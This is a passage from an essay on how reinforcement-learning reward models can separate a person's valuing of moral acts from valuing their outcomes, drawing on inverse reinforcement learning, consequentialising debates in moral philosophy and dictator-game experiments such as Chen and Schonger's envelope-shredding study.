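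This problem is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, in which machine learning researchers infer a reward function from someone's choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a researcher who only wants to imitate someone doesn't need her true reward function, but one who wants to understand her motives does. The true reward function also matters for predicting what she will do in new circumstances. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a rule that describes their past behaviour may not describe their future behaviour.

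An early result shows which rewards are equivalent even when the environment changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how one can alter a reward function without altering the best policy. Apart from changing its scale, one can add a term of this form:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Adding this term is called potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change can lead to worse policies unless one assumes something about the environment. Replacing R with its average A assumes that T stays fixed.

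Shaping can make a reward for an outcome look like a reward for an act. Suppose the dictator seals her chosen division in an envelope, and both players get their money the next day. With a state-based w of 4, an equal split is worth 9 to her when the money arrives. Let Φ be 4 while the envelope holds an equal split and 0 in every other state. Without discounting, shaping adds 4 when she seals an equal split in the envelope and subtracts 4 when the money arrives. She gets 4 at once and 5 the next day, which looks like a warm glow followed by a payment.

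The shaped and action-based rewards give different totals if the envelope gets lost and the experimenter imposes the 8/2 division instead. The shaped reward gives the dictator 4 on the first day and 8 − 4 = 4 on the second, for a total of 8, the same as the original state-based reward. With an action-based reward, she would keep the 4 from the first day and also get eight dollars, for a total of 12. So feeling good at the moment of giving doesn't show that a person values the act, because she may be enjoying the expected outcome in advance. If she is, her disappointment when the outcome fails should cancel the earlier pleasure.

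Ng and colleagues also traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential. Taken literally, an action-based norm has a similar bug. If the dictator got a reward of w for every equal split and could cancel and repeat her decision as often as she liked before the payout, she would keep splitting the same $10 for ever. A reward for the final division avoids this problem because there is only one final division. A defender of the action view would presumably limit the reward to one per occasion, but would then have to specify what counts as an occasion.

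### How a second environment separates the rewards

Cao and colleagues study people who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. If splitting equally has an advantage of D over keeping eight dollars, the probability of splitting is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/λ))

λ measures how random the choices are. If λ is 1 and D is 1, the person splits equally about 73 per cent of the time. How often she chooses an option therefore shows how strongly she prefers it.

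Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities would not reveal her rewards. Cao and colleagues explain why by counting. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown. Whatever values we assign to the states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed choices.

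Cao and colleagues describe the underlying challenge as separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states. The dispute between the action view and the outcome view is an instance of this problem, because in the dictator game a reward for the act is immediate and a reward for the division belongs to a future state.

They prove that observing choices in two sufficiently different environments is enough. Either no single reward function fits both sets of choices, or the choices determine it up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The computer that sometimes overrules the dictator provides a simple example. Let x be the value of the equal division to her and y the value of choosing it. Then:

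D = y + p(x − 3)

In the ordinary game p is 1, and D reveals only the sum of x and y. If D is 1, that sum is 4. A second observation at a p of 0.5 shows how it divides:

- If D is 0.5, x is 4 and y is 0, so she values only the outcome.
- If D is 2.5, x is 0 and y is 4, so she values only the act.
- If D is 1.5, x and y are both 2.

A delay can serve the same purpose as a chance of being overruled. If the dictator gets w for her act today but the money and the equal division arrive much later, she discounts both of them but not w. D then becomes y + γ(x − 3), with γ in place of p. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors can also identify a reward.

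These calculations assume that the researcher knows λ. If she doesn't, she can vary the number of dollars at stake and use the effect on people's choices to set the scale. The two environments also have to differ substantially, or she will need many observations to tell the two dictators apart. With a λ of 1, lowering p from 1 to 0.95 changes the share of equal splits from 73 to 72 per cent for the state-based dictator and to 76 per cent for the action-based one. Lowering p to 0.1 changes the shares to about 53 and 98 per cent. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that estimates become unstable when the equations that separate the rewards are nearly redundant.

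They also derive a condition under which a reward that depends only on states can explain someone's choices. In this example, D must be proportional to p, so halving p halves her preference for the equal split. If she still prefers to choose the equal split when p is zero and her choice changes nothing, y must be positive. Crumpler and Grossman's donors were in a similar position, because their gifts left the charity's total unchanged.

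This all assumes that the reward function stays the same when p changes, which a defender of the action view can deny. Suppose a dictator's reward for choosing the equal split is pw, so that it shrinks as her choice becomes less likely to take effect. The equal split's advantage is then pw − 3p = p(w − 3), the same as for a state-based dictator. This explanation requires a different reward for every p, while the outcome view requires only one, but people's choices alone can't rule it out. Some change in the reward is also plausible, because Morris and Cushman note that the dictator game has notoriously fickle norms, and people may think that a norm of sharing hardly applies to a choice that will probably have no effect.

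The inference also depends on a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate call errors in this model misspecification, and regard some of it as unavoidable because human preferences relate to behaviour in such complex ways. Suppose someone splits equally out of habit 73 per cent of the time, whatever p is. With a λ of 1, D appears to be 1 in every version of the game. The formula then gives an x of 3 and a y of 1, and the researcher concludes that she values both the equal division and the act of choosing it, when she may value neither.

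A norm that narrows the options a person considers would mislead the researcher in a different way. If the dictator never considers keeping eight dollars, she always splits equally, and the researcher infers that w is very large. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person is choosing from can be catastrophic for this kind of inference. The researcher also can't simply learn the model of choice from the same data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that if an algorithm learns both the rewards and the model from the same behaviour and favours simple explanations, some badly wrong solutions will always remain.

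### What each dictator would do

The table gives the predictions for choices without randomness. It lists the value of the chosen option before that of the best alternative. It assumes that the money is a windfall except in the last row, that the norm prescribes an equal split except where the norm changes, and that letting a split stand doesn't count as making one.

| Situation | State-based | Action-based | Context-dependent | Abstract rule |
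|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, w = 4 | Splits equally (9, 8) | Splits equally (9, 8) | Splits equally (9, 8) | Splits equally (9, 8) |
| Choice takes effect half the time, w = 2 | Keeps eight (8, 7.5) | Splits equally (8.5, 8) | Splits equally (8.5, 8) | Splits equally (8.5, 8) |
| Equal split stands unless vetoed, w = 4 | Lets it stand (9, 8) | Vetoes (8, 5) | Vetoes (8, 5) | Vetoes (8, 5), or lets it stand (9, 8) if the norm requires that |
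| Norm becomes "keep seven, give three", w = 4 | Splits equally (9, 8) | Splits equally (9, 8) | Splits equally (9, 8) | Keeps seven (11, 8) |
| Dictator has earned the money, w = 4 | Splits equally (9, 8) | Splits equally (9, 8) | Keeps eight (8, 5) | Splits equally (9, 8), or keeps eight (8, 5) if the norm exempts earnings |

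## Whether a valued action can always be rewritten as a valued outcome

The predictions for the four dictators depend on the assumption that a state includes only how much money each person has. A sceptic can reject this assumption because people also care about how a division came about, so a full description of the state might include what the dictator did. A reward for an act then becomes a reward for a state, and the action view and the outcome view start to seem different only in wording.

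### Recording the act in the state

Take the game in which a computer carries out the dictator's choice half the time and otherwise imposes the 8/2 division. If each state also records her last action, there are three possible end states:

- (5, 5), after she chose the equal split
- (8, 2), after she chose the equal split
- (8, 2), after she chose to keep eight dollars

Her reward can now be:

R(s') = own dollars + w if s' records that she chose "split equally"

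This reward is state-based because it depends only on the state she reaches. If w is 2, she values choosing the split at 8.5 and keeping eight dollars at 8, as the action-based dictator does.

The same construction works for any reward function. Replace each state with a record, z' = (s, a, s'), of the previous state, the last action and the present state. After action a in state s, the record (s, a, s') has the probability T(s, a, s'), and any record that misstates what happened has a probability of zero. Then let:

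R⁺(z') = R(s, a, s')

Each record has the same probability and reward as the transition it describes, so every action keeps the same Q and the person makes the same choices. This construction works in every environment because R⁺ contains no probabilities. The earlier conversion from valued outcomes to valued actions averaged a state-based reward over the transition probabilities T, so it held only while T stayed fixed.

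Rewriting a valued action as a valued outcome makes the model much larger. A game with 10 states and 4 actions can need 400 records. But a sceptic can reply that this is only an inconvenience for the modeller. If two descriptions of a person predict the same choices in every possible environment, it is hard to see what difference between them could remain. The self-image explanation of warm glow similarly includes the donor's belief about her gift in the state.

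### How philosophers turn duties into outcomes

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about rewriting valued actions as valued outcomes. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. That seems to conflict with duties such as keeping promises, which can require an act with worse results. Consequentialising a duty means ranking outcomes so that the dutiful act always has the best one.

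In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished a culmination outcome, which is the final result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it, such as the act of choosing. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so a preference over culmination outcomes can't explain her reluctance, but a preference over comprehensive outcomes can, because it can rank being given the chair above grabbing it. Sen's point was that the act of choice matters to people, and the sceptic must also claim that it matters only as part of an outcome.

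*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a general recipe that the philosopher James Dreier gave in 1993. We take whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. For a theory that forbids lying absolutely, S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) says that, roughly, each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

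The words "her own" are necessary, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his. If every broken promise is equally bad, whoever breaks it, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his. The common-sense view is that he should keep it. To reach that conclusion, consequentialisers let the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person, so that Abe ranks his own broken promise as worse than two broken promises by other people.

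Dreier concludes that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. In his later paper, *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011), he argues that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, and that the two differ only in notation. The encyclopedia compares this to giving the temperature of boiling water as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

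Douglas Portmore, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, uses the same rewriting for a different purpose. He thinks the consequentialist version can be a better theory because it explains why acts are right. On his view, people who act intentionally always aim to bring about some outcome, even if it is only the outcome in which they perform that very act. So their reasons for acting come from their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Abe should keep his promise because he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps it, and he should prefer that outcome because he has a special responsibility for his own conduct.

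Critics reply that this gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued in the early twentieth century that if we think broken promises are bad, it is only because we think breaking a promise is wrong. Portmore and his critics can agree on what Abe should do and still disagree about why, which counts against Dreier's claim that only the notation differs.

One can also rewrite a theory that values outcomes as one that values actions. Kant's followers hold that right acts show proper respect for humanity. Utilitarianism becomes a Kantian theory once we add the assumption that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the most pleasure. So being able to restate a reward for an act as a reward for a state is no evidence for the outcome view.

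### Theories that resist the rewriting

Brown argues that some moral theories have no consequentialist counterpart at all. He defines consequentialism generously, as the claim that a single complete ranking of possible worlds exists such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones that rank highest. He makes no claim about what explains what. He then proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

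- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same possible worlds, the same options are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality, because it requires Abe and Bert each to protect his own promise. Theories with absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition, because if it is always wrong to violate a right, and someone cannot avoid violating some right, everything she could do is wrong.

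To show how a theory can violate dominance, Brown invents a version of utilitarianism in which an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being of every alternative. Suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units. The threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If an option that produces 60 replaces the one that produces 120, the threshold falls to 80, and both 100 and 80 are right. This violates dominance because 80 has become right although 100 is still available.

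Some ordinary manners also violate dominance. Sen discusses people who want as large a slice of cake as possible but won't take the largest one on offer. Such a person takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one. If someone else takes the large slice first, she takes the small one even though the medium one is still available, so no ranking of slices fits both choices.

These limits apply less strongly to a reward function than to a moral theory. A reward function belongs to one person, so it can give her own promises more weight than Bert's. It can also depend on the available options, so the cake eater may get a reward for the size of her slice and a penalty for taking the largest on the plate. Only dilemmas are a serious problem, because a reward function can't represent the judgement that she must not take any of the options. It can penalise them all, but at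 least one always has the highest Q. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests ranking the options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but action values are numbers and can't be ranked that way.

Brown anticipates the reply that rankings could vary with the person or with the options, and objects that too many rankings would then fit. "Abe breaks his promise" may have one place in Abe's ranking and another in Bert's. We never need to compare the two places to judge a choice, because nobody chooses both as Abe and as Bert. We can therefore move all of Bert's outcomes above or below all of Abe's without changing any verdict. So no one thing is "the good" that everybody should maximise. A psychologist doesn't need there to be one, but she faces a similar problem. The more details she includes in the state, the fewer choices bear on the value of any particular state, and the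 less she can learn from her data about what someone values.

### The same choices for different reasons

The sceptic's argument assumes that a theory of what people value is only a theory of what they choose. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a way to reject this assumption. They represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in each context and how they matter. Two theories can agree about every choice but disagree about which properties matter. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where deontic content means verdicts about right and wrong.

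The properties that matter to someone may not belong to the option alone. Discussing their work, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone deciding whether to take a biscuit. She may care whether taking it would be polite, and politeness isn't a property of the biscuit. A model has to describe the options finely enough to include everything she cares about, but such a description can also include much that she doesn't care about, such as which hand she uses.

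This distinction weakens the case for a merely verbal dispute. When we add the last action to the state, we make it possible for the action to matter, but we don't say that it does. In the enlarged model, the two views still make different claims about the part of the reward that comes from the norm:

- Outcome view: R⁺(s, a, s') is the same for every a.
- Action view: R⁺(s, a, s') is the same for every s'.

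These are the original definitions in the new notation, and the computer game distinguishes them as well as it did before. So rewriting doesn't turn one theory into the other. The sceptic is right that when states record acts, a state-based reward need not be an outcome view.

Theories of internalisation cover more than choice. They also describe which features of a situation a person represents and values, which affects what she notices, remembers and learns. Suppose a child has come to value equal shares. When she first sees a machine that deals out sweets evenly, she should like the result without further training, because she already treats equal shares alike however they arise. If she has instead come to value the act of sharing, she should be indifferent to what the machine does. A model with enlarged states can describe either child, but predicting how a child will react requires a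 further claim about which states she treats as the same.

When two theories predict the same choice in every case, only this kind of evidence can distinguish them. It is harder to collect, and people's reports of their reasons are unreliable, but the difference between the two children is still more than a difference in how we describe them.

### Promises and the limits of Markov reward

A theorist might avoid the problems caused by recording acts by letting states describe only present circumstances, but some norms then become impossible to express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to perform a task and can guide him only by choosing a Markov reward function, which can't depend on earlier events. Alice can specify the task by listing the acceptable policies. The reward function succeeds if every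 acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal value.

Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no such reward function exists. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is Bob's position. Bob may go left everywhere or up everywhere. But if left and up are both optimal in every square, he loses no reward by going left in one square and up in the next, which the task forbids. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal.

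Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and Bob must take each action in exactly one of the states. Promises can have much the same structure. Suppose a guest promises on Monday to bring either bread or wine to a dinner on Friday. Either promise is fine, but she should bring what she promised. If Friday's state records only that it is Friday, her total reward is the sum of one number for what she promises and another for what she brings:

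| Monday | Friday | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Promises bread | Brings bread | a + c |
| Promises bread | Brings wine | a + d |
| Promises wine | Brings wine | b + d |
| Promises wine | Brings bread | b + c |

The totals for the two kept promises add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two broken ones. The kept promises therefore can't both be worth more than both of the broken ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting Friday's reward doesn't change this, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row.

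A norm that forbids only one combination of actions is easier to approximate. Suppose a guest may drink, and may drive home, but may not do both. If not drinking earns her 1 and taking a taxi earns her 1, drinking and driving earns a total of 0, less than any permitted combination. However, the best combination, with a total of 2, is to stay sober and take a taxi. She never breaks the norm, but she does more than it requires, because the reward at the end of the evening can't depend on what she drank.

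Abel and colleagues tested how widespread such cases are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. This matters for theories of internalisation, which usually claim that a person carries the same values from one situation to the next.

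Rewards also can't make a random policy the only best one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A similar norm might require a parent with one spare ticket to choose between her children at random. If giving the ticket to either child earns the same reward, always giving it to the elder is as good as choosing at random. The parent can be rewarded for fairness only if "toss a coin" is one of her actions, or if the state records how she chose.

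The solution is to record more information in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the counterexample. For the dinner guest, Friday's state has to record what she promised. A reward of 1 for bringing what she promised then gives a total of 1 in both cases where she keeps her promise and 0 in both cases where she breaks it. Norms about taking turns, repaying debts and returning favours need the same kind of record.

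### What the state may record

A ban on recording past acts in the state would be too strict, because neither view could then account for promises. But if the state can record anything, an outcome theorist can explain any choice by adding another detail to it. The dispute has content only if theorists accept some limits between these extremes.

The most important limit comes from the definition of the outcome view, which lets the state record what happened earlier but doesn't let the reward for a result depend on whether the person herself produced it. Suppose the dinner guest promised wine but falls ill, and a friend delivers a bottle without telling the hosts that it isn't from the guest. The guest should be satisfied if she values the hosts' having the wine they were promised, but she should still feel that something is missing if she values keeping her word by her own effort. Both rewards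 use the record of Monday's promise, but only the second depends on who brought the bottle.

This is close to Brown's condition of agent neutrality. It makes no difference in a model of a single person's choices, but it keeps the outcome view distinct from the action view. It also allows intermediate theories. For example, someone may care that people keep their promises, and not just that promised goods arrive. She values acts, but she values everyone's acts equally, so she would break one promise of her own to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. Her values have the structure of an outcome view in which the outcome includes other people's acts. An experiment in which only the dictator can act could not distinguish her from someone who cares only about keeping her own promises.

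Theorists should also choose the features of the state before they see the results, and use the same ones across experiments. If a dictator's state includes who earned the money in one game, it should include that in the next. A theorist who adds "the other player knows" to the state to explain why people pay to leave a dictator game should expect that feature to affect giving in other games.

Finally, the state should contain only what the person can perceive or remember. Abel and colleagues similarly note that Alice may know far more about a task than Bob can represent. A reward for an equal division "that began with an act of mine" can't influence someone who doesn't know that her act began it. Researchers can test what people perceive or remember separately from choice, by asking what they noticed or by hiding a feature and seeing whether their behaviour changes. Such tests aren't conclusive,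 since people may respond to features they cannot report, but they prevent theorists from adding features at will.

### A cost for lying is not a ban on lying

Even a reward that clearly attaches to a person's own acts is weaker than many people take a norm to be. Suppose a woman is planning a surprise party for a friend, and he asks what she is doing on Saturday. If she invents a visit to her aunt, he will drop the subject. If she declines to answer, he will become suspicious, and tomorrow she will have to tell three lies to save the surprise. Each lie costs her 1, and spoiling the surprise would cost her 10. Without discounting:

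- Q(s₀, lie) = −1
- Q(s₀, decline to answer) = −3

An agent whose reward function penalises lying may tell one lie today to avoid telling three tomorrow. She would prefer never to lie, but the model adds up rewards over time, so she weighs the penalties for her future lies against the penalty for lying now. With a discount factor of γ per day, tomorrow's three lies count for 3γ and today's counts for 1, so she lies today unless γ is below one third.

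A larger penalty stops her from lying only in some cases. If each lie carries a penalty of 11, she declines to lie today, and tomorrow she lets the surprise fail, because losing 10 is better than losing 11. But she would still lie to avoid losing more than 11. And if she knows that she will panic and lie tomorrow once her friend becomes suspicious, no penalty is large enough, because three lies always carry three times the penalty of one.

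An infinite penalty doesn't solve this, because one infinite loss is no smaller than three, so she has no reason to prefer either option. Dreier's method for representing absolute duties avoids infinity by comparing the number of lies first and considering other results only to break ties, but she still lies today because one lie is fewer than three.

We can design a reward that imitates a ban. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that for any rule that permits certain actions in each state, a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others makes a policy optimal if and only if it follows the rule. To apply this to the woman who panics, we would have to exempt tomorrow's lies because she won't be able to help them. She then gets 0 for declining today and −1 for lying, so she declines. This reward no longer represents a dislike of lying, since she doesn't mind bringing about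 a situation in which she is bound to lie. It also represents only the rule. If she cares about the party as well, the penalty has to be larger than anything she could gain by lying, and in a new environment she may be able to gain more than the penalty.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a different account of duties. He held that rights are side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of rights. Suppose someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. A side constraint forbids you to kill the one, even though you should under a theory that merely counts violated rights as bad, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". An action-based reward reproduces part of this view. Someone who loses 100 whenever she herself kills, and nothing when others do, refuses to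 kill one person to save two from another killer. But she would kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow, which a side constraint also forbids. According to the encyclopedia, it is still disputed whether consequentialists can explain this second prohibition.

The simplest way to represent a side constraint in a Markov decision process is to remove the forbidden act from the set of actions available in each state. That set is the last of the four places where Morris and Cushman suggest a norm can operate. With the act removed, the woman planning the party chooses only between declining to answer and changing the subject. If a norm removes every option, however, the model can't predict what she will do, whereas with a reward function she would still choose the least bad one.

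Some psychological evidence suggests that people treat certain options as closed. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a human life, against money. In one study, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he decided to save the boy. If they had simply placed a very high value on a life, they should not have held careful thought against him when it led to the right answer. Their reaction makes more sense if they believed he shouldn't have considered the alternative. But the study tested how people judge someone else's deliberation, and they may privately weigh such trade-offs themselves.

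Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, looked more directly at which options come to mind. They asked adults to judge, either quickly or after reflection, whether various events were possible. People more often called immoral acts impossible when they answered quickly, although nothing physically prevented those acts. This fits the idea that people's automatic sense of their options leaves out immoral ones. But quick answers also classed irrational acts as impossible more often, so people may leave out whatever they rarely have reason to do, not specifically what norms forbid. Calling an act impossible in a questionnaire is also not the same as failing to consider it when money is at stake.

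Reflection restored many of these options, so this kind of exclusion is quite unlike Nozick's side constraints. A person bound by a side constraint can think about the forbidden act at length and still refuse, whereas someone who complies only because the act didn't occur to her may stop complying once somebody mentions it. A researcher could test for this difference by telling some dictators that they may keep nine dollars. Those who had overlooked the option and place no value on sharing should now take the money. For those who value the equal split or the act of splitting, the reminder should make little difference, but a large enough sum should change their minds. For those who observe a side constraint, neither the reminder nor a larger sum should change what they do.

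## Experiments that separate the act from its outcome

Experimenters have separated acts from their outcomes by making it uncertain whether a choice will take effect, letting a machine produce the division, renaming the options, and making a good result depend on a lie or a bribe. Few of these experiments varied whether a norm was present, so the experiments are better evidence about what people value than about how people came to value it.

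### Envelopes that may go into a shredder

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, asked people in Zurich aged 18 to 30 to divide 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) between themselves and the charity Doctors Without Borders. Each participant wrote down her decision and sealed it in an envelope. The experimenters then spun a wheel to decide which envelopes to open and which to shred unread. Some participants knew that the chance of opening was 15 in 16, and others that it was 3 in 16. After shredding an envelope, the experimenters gave the charity a fixed amount, which was nothing for some participants and the full 20 francs for others.

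If nobody learns what a participant wrote in a shredded envelope, she can't have written it to impress the charity or the experimenters. To make the secrecy believable, Chen and Schonger demonstrated the wheel and the shredder beforehand and opened the shredder's bin for inspection.

People gave 25 per cent of the money when the experimenters would probably open the envelope, and 38 per cent when they would probably shred it. Chen and Schonger argue that someone who cared only about outcomes, or only about duty, would not respond to the probability in this way.

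They assume that a person who cares only about outcomes respects first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that she never prefers a dominated gamble. One gamble dominates another if it gives her at least as good a chance of an outcome that meets her standard, however high she sets it. Suppose she would rather give 5 francs than 8 when her choice is certain to count. If her choice has only a 3/16 chance of counting, either amount leaves a 13/16 chance of the same fixed donation, and giving 5 yields the result she prefers in the remaining 3/16. Giving 5 therefore dominates giving 8, and this holds whenever her choice has any chance of counting.

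This proof covers any ranking of outcomes, whereas the earlier example of a computer that sometimes overrules the dictator gave the same answer for only one state-based reward. The proof also doesn't assume that people weight rewards by their exact probabilities, so it applies to those who exaggerate small chances. Chen and Schonger (2022) point out in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values* that it also covers a giver who cares what the recipient thinks of her, because the recipient can infer her choice only if it takes effect.

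A person driven purely by duty ranks acts by duty first and considers results only to choose between acts that fulfil her duty equally well. If her duty is to give at least 5 francs, any gift from 5 to 20 francs fulfils it, and she picks the one whose result she likes best. The probability doesn't change what her duty requires or, by the argument from dominance, which of the permitted results she prefers.

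Someone with both motives trades them against each other. Suppose she values her own francs at face value but thinks she should give 8, and loses (8 − d)²/8 if she gives d francs. If π is the chance that the experimenters open her envelope, the part of her expected reward that depends on d is:

−πd − (8 − d)²/8

An extra franc costs her only π francs on average, but it brings her gift closer to 8 francs whatever happens to the envelope. Her best gift is therefore 8 − 4π francs. She gives 4.25 francs when π is 15/16 and 7.25 when it is 3/16, or 21 and 36 per cent of the 20 francs. The action-based dictators in the earlier examples were mixed in this sense, because they valued their own dollars as well as the act.

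So a change in giving is evidence of mixed motives, but a constant gift would be hard to interpret, because both pure types give a constant amount. So does a person with mixed motives whose duty and interests favour the same gift.

The Zurich evidence is weak. Chen and Schonger could analyse only the 71 envelopes they had opened, out of 264 participants' envelopes. The effect was significant at the 10 per cent level in a regression, and a comparison of medians gave p = 0.04. In a larger online experiment, 902 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, could give the Red Cross any part of a 50-cent bonus. The chance that their choice would count ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. Workers gave 18 per cent of the bonus when their choice was certain to count and 27 per cent when the chance was 1 per cent. The trend was significant at the 5 per cent level, although the probability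 explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in gifts.

The online experiment had no shredder, so the experimenters saw every choice. Chen and Schonger suggest that strong feelings about the experimenter would make gifts vary less with the probability that the choice counts, but they could also make gifts vary more. A worker who wants to look generous can do so with a large gift whether or not it counts, but she loses the money only if it does. She would therefore give more when her choice probably won't count, just like someone who values giving itself. Only the small Zurich experiment rules this out. Shredding a participant's envelope there kept other people from judging her choice, but she would still remember what she wrote, so it could affect her opinion of herself.

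The online results also put an upper limit on how much people value giving for its own sake. At a 1 per cent chance, giving away all 50 cents costs half a cent on average. Anyone who valued that act at more than half a cent would have gained by giving everything, yet workers chose to keep 73 per cent on average. Many of them may not have valued giving at all, or they may have valued giving a modest share. The second explanation fits Chen and Schonger's estimate that duty alone would lead the average person to give about 25 per cent.

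### Fair chances and careless choices

Someone who cares only about outcomes might still respond to the probability if her preferences violate dominance. For example, a parent may not mind which of her two children gets a treat, but prefer a fair coin toss to a draw that favours one of them. Chen and Schonger show that this preference violates dominance, which requires gambles between equally good outcomes to be equally good. In the envelope experiment, someone with a similar concern might care about how much the charity can expect to receive on average.

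Suppose she wants the charity to receive 5 francs on average. If it gets nothing after shredding, she gives 5.33 francs when the chance of opening is 15 in 16. When the chance is 3 in 16, even her whole 20 francs would bring the average to only 3.75, so she gives everything. If the charity gets 20 francs after shredding, she gives 4 francs at the high chance. At the low chance, the charity would average 16.25 francs without her help, so she gives nothing. Her gifts would thus rise in the first version of the experiment and fall in the second as opening became less likely.

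In fact, gifts rose in both versions:

| What the charity gets after shredding | Average gift, 15/16 chance of opening | Average gift, 3/16 chance of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 40% |
| All the money | 20% | 34% |

Each of these averages comes from only about 18 people, but the online experiment found an effect in the same direction. It used four versions of the fixed donation. In each version, Chen and Schonger estimate that gifts were 5 to 8 percentage points lower at certainty than at a probability near zero, although none of the four estimates was statistically significant on its own.

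Careless choice is harder to rule out. Deciding how much to give takes effort, which is wasted if the envelope goes into the shredder. A person who cares only about outcomes might use a rule of thumb instead, such as giving half. If so, people should decide faster when their choice is unlikely to count. In Zurich, they took about as long at either probability, and those who took longer did not give less. Online, Chen and Schonger knew only how long the whole session took, including a typing task. Sessions were shorter when the choice was certain to count, but they should have been longer if people chose carelessly when it was unlikely to count.

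Time is only a crude measure of thought, however, and the size of the gifts doesn't show whether people gave more out of carelessness or a sense of duty. People who choose at random between nothing and everything give half on average. If about half of the Zurich participants had stopped thinking when the probability was low and given at random, the average would have risen from 25 to about 38 per cent, as it did. A better test would use a decision in which most people already give more than half but think they should give still more. Carelessness would then lower their gifts at low probabilities, while a sense of duty would raise them.

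Chen and Schonger also discuss an experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim in which dictators gave more when their choice was more likely to count. The recipients were in the room and knew the probability, but couldn't tell whether a low payment came from the dictator or from chance. A dictator could therefore hide a stingy choice more easily when chance was more likely to decide the payment. This suggests that concern about an audience can reverse the effect that Chen and Schonger found.

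### Offers from people and offers from machines

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount used an ultimatum game over $10 to test whether responders' demands depend on who or what divides the money. Responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. The average was $2.91 when the proposer was another player who kept the rest, $2.08 when the offer came from a third party with nothing to gain, and $1.20 when it came from a random device.

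Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher kept the human proposer in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), but varied what else he could have offered. In each of four small ultimatum games, he could propose to keep eight points and give two. Only the alternative differed. Forty-five responders decided in advance whether to refuse the 8/2 offer in each game:

| The proposer's alternative (his points first) | Responders who refused 8/2 |
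|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

Accepting gave the responder two points in every game, and refusing left both players with nothing. If her reward depended only on these payoffs, she should have refused in all four games or in none. Fehr and Schmidt's linear function predicts this, and in the population they assumed, 70 per cent of responders would refuse a fifth of the money every time. Each responder decided in all four games, so comparing them may have exaggerated the differences in refusal rates. The comparison is unlikely to have created all of these differences, since a proposer who could have split equally and didn't has clearly behaved worse than one who had no choice.

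These results are evidence against a reward that depends only on payoffs, but not for the action view, because the responders were reacting to someone else's acts. Refusing 8/2 is the same act in all four games, so a fixed reward for refusing would also predict the same refusal rate in each. A reward for refusing that depends on context could explain the pattern if responders value refusing people who could have been fair. But an outcome theorist can also explain it by including the proposer's intentions in the state and supposing that responders dislike seeing greedy proposers gain.

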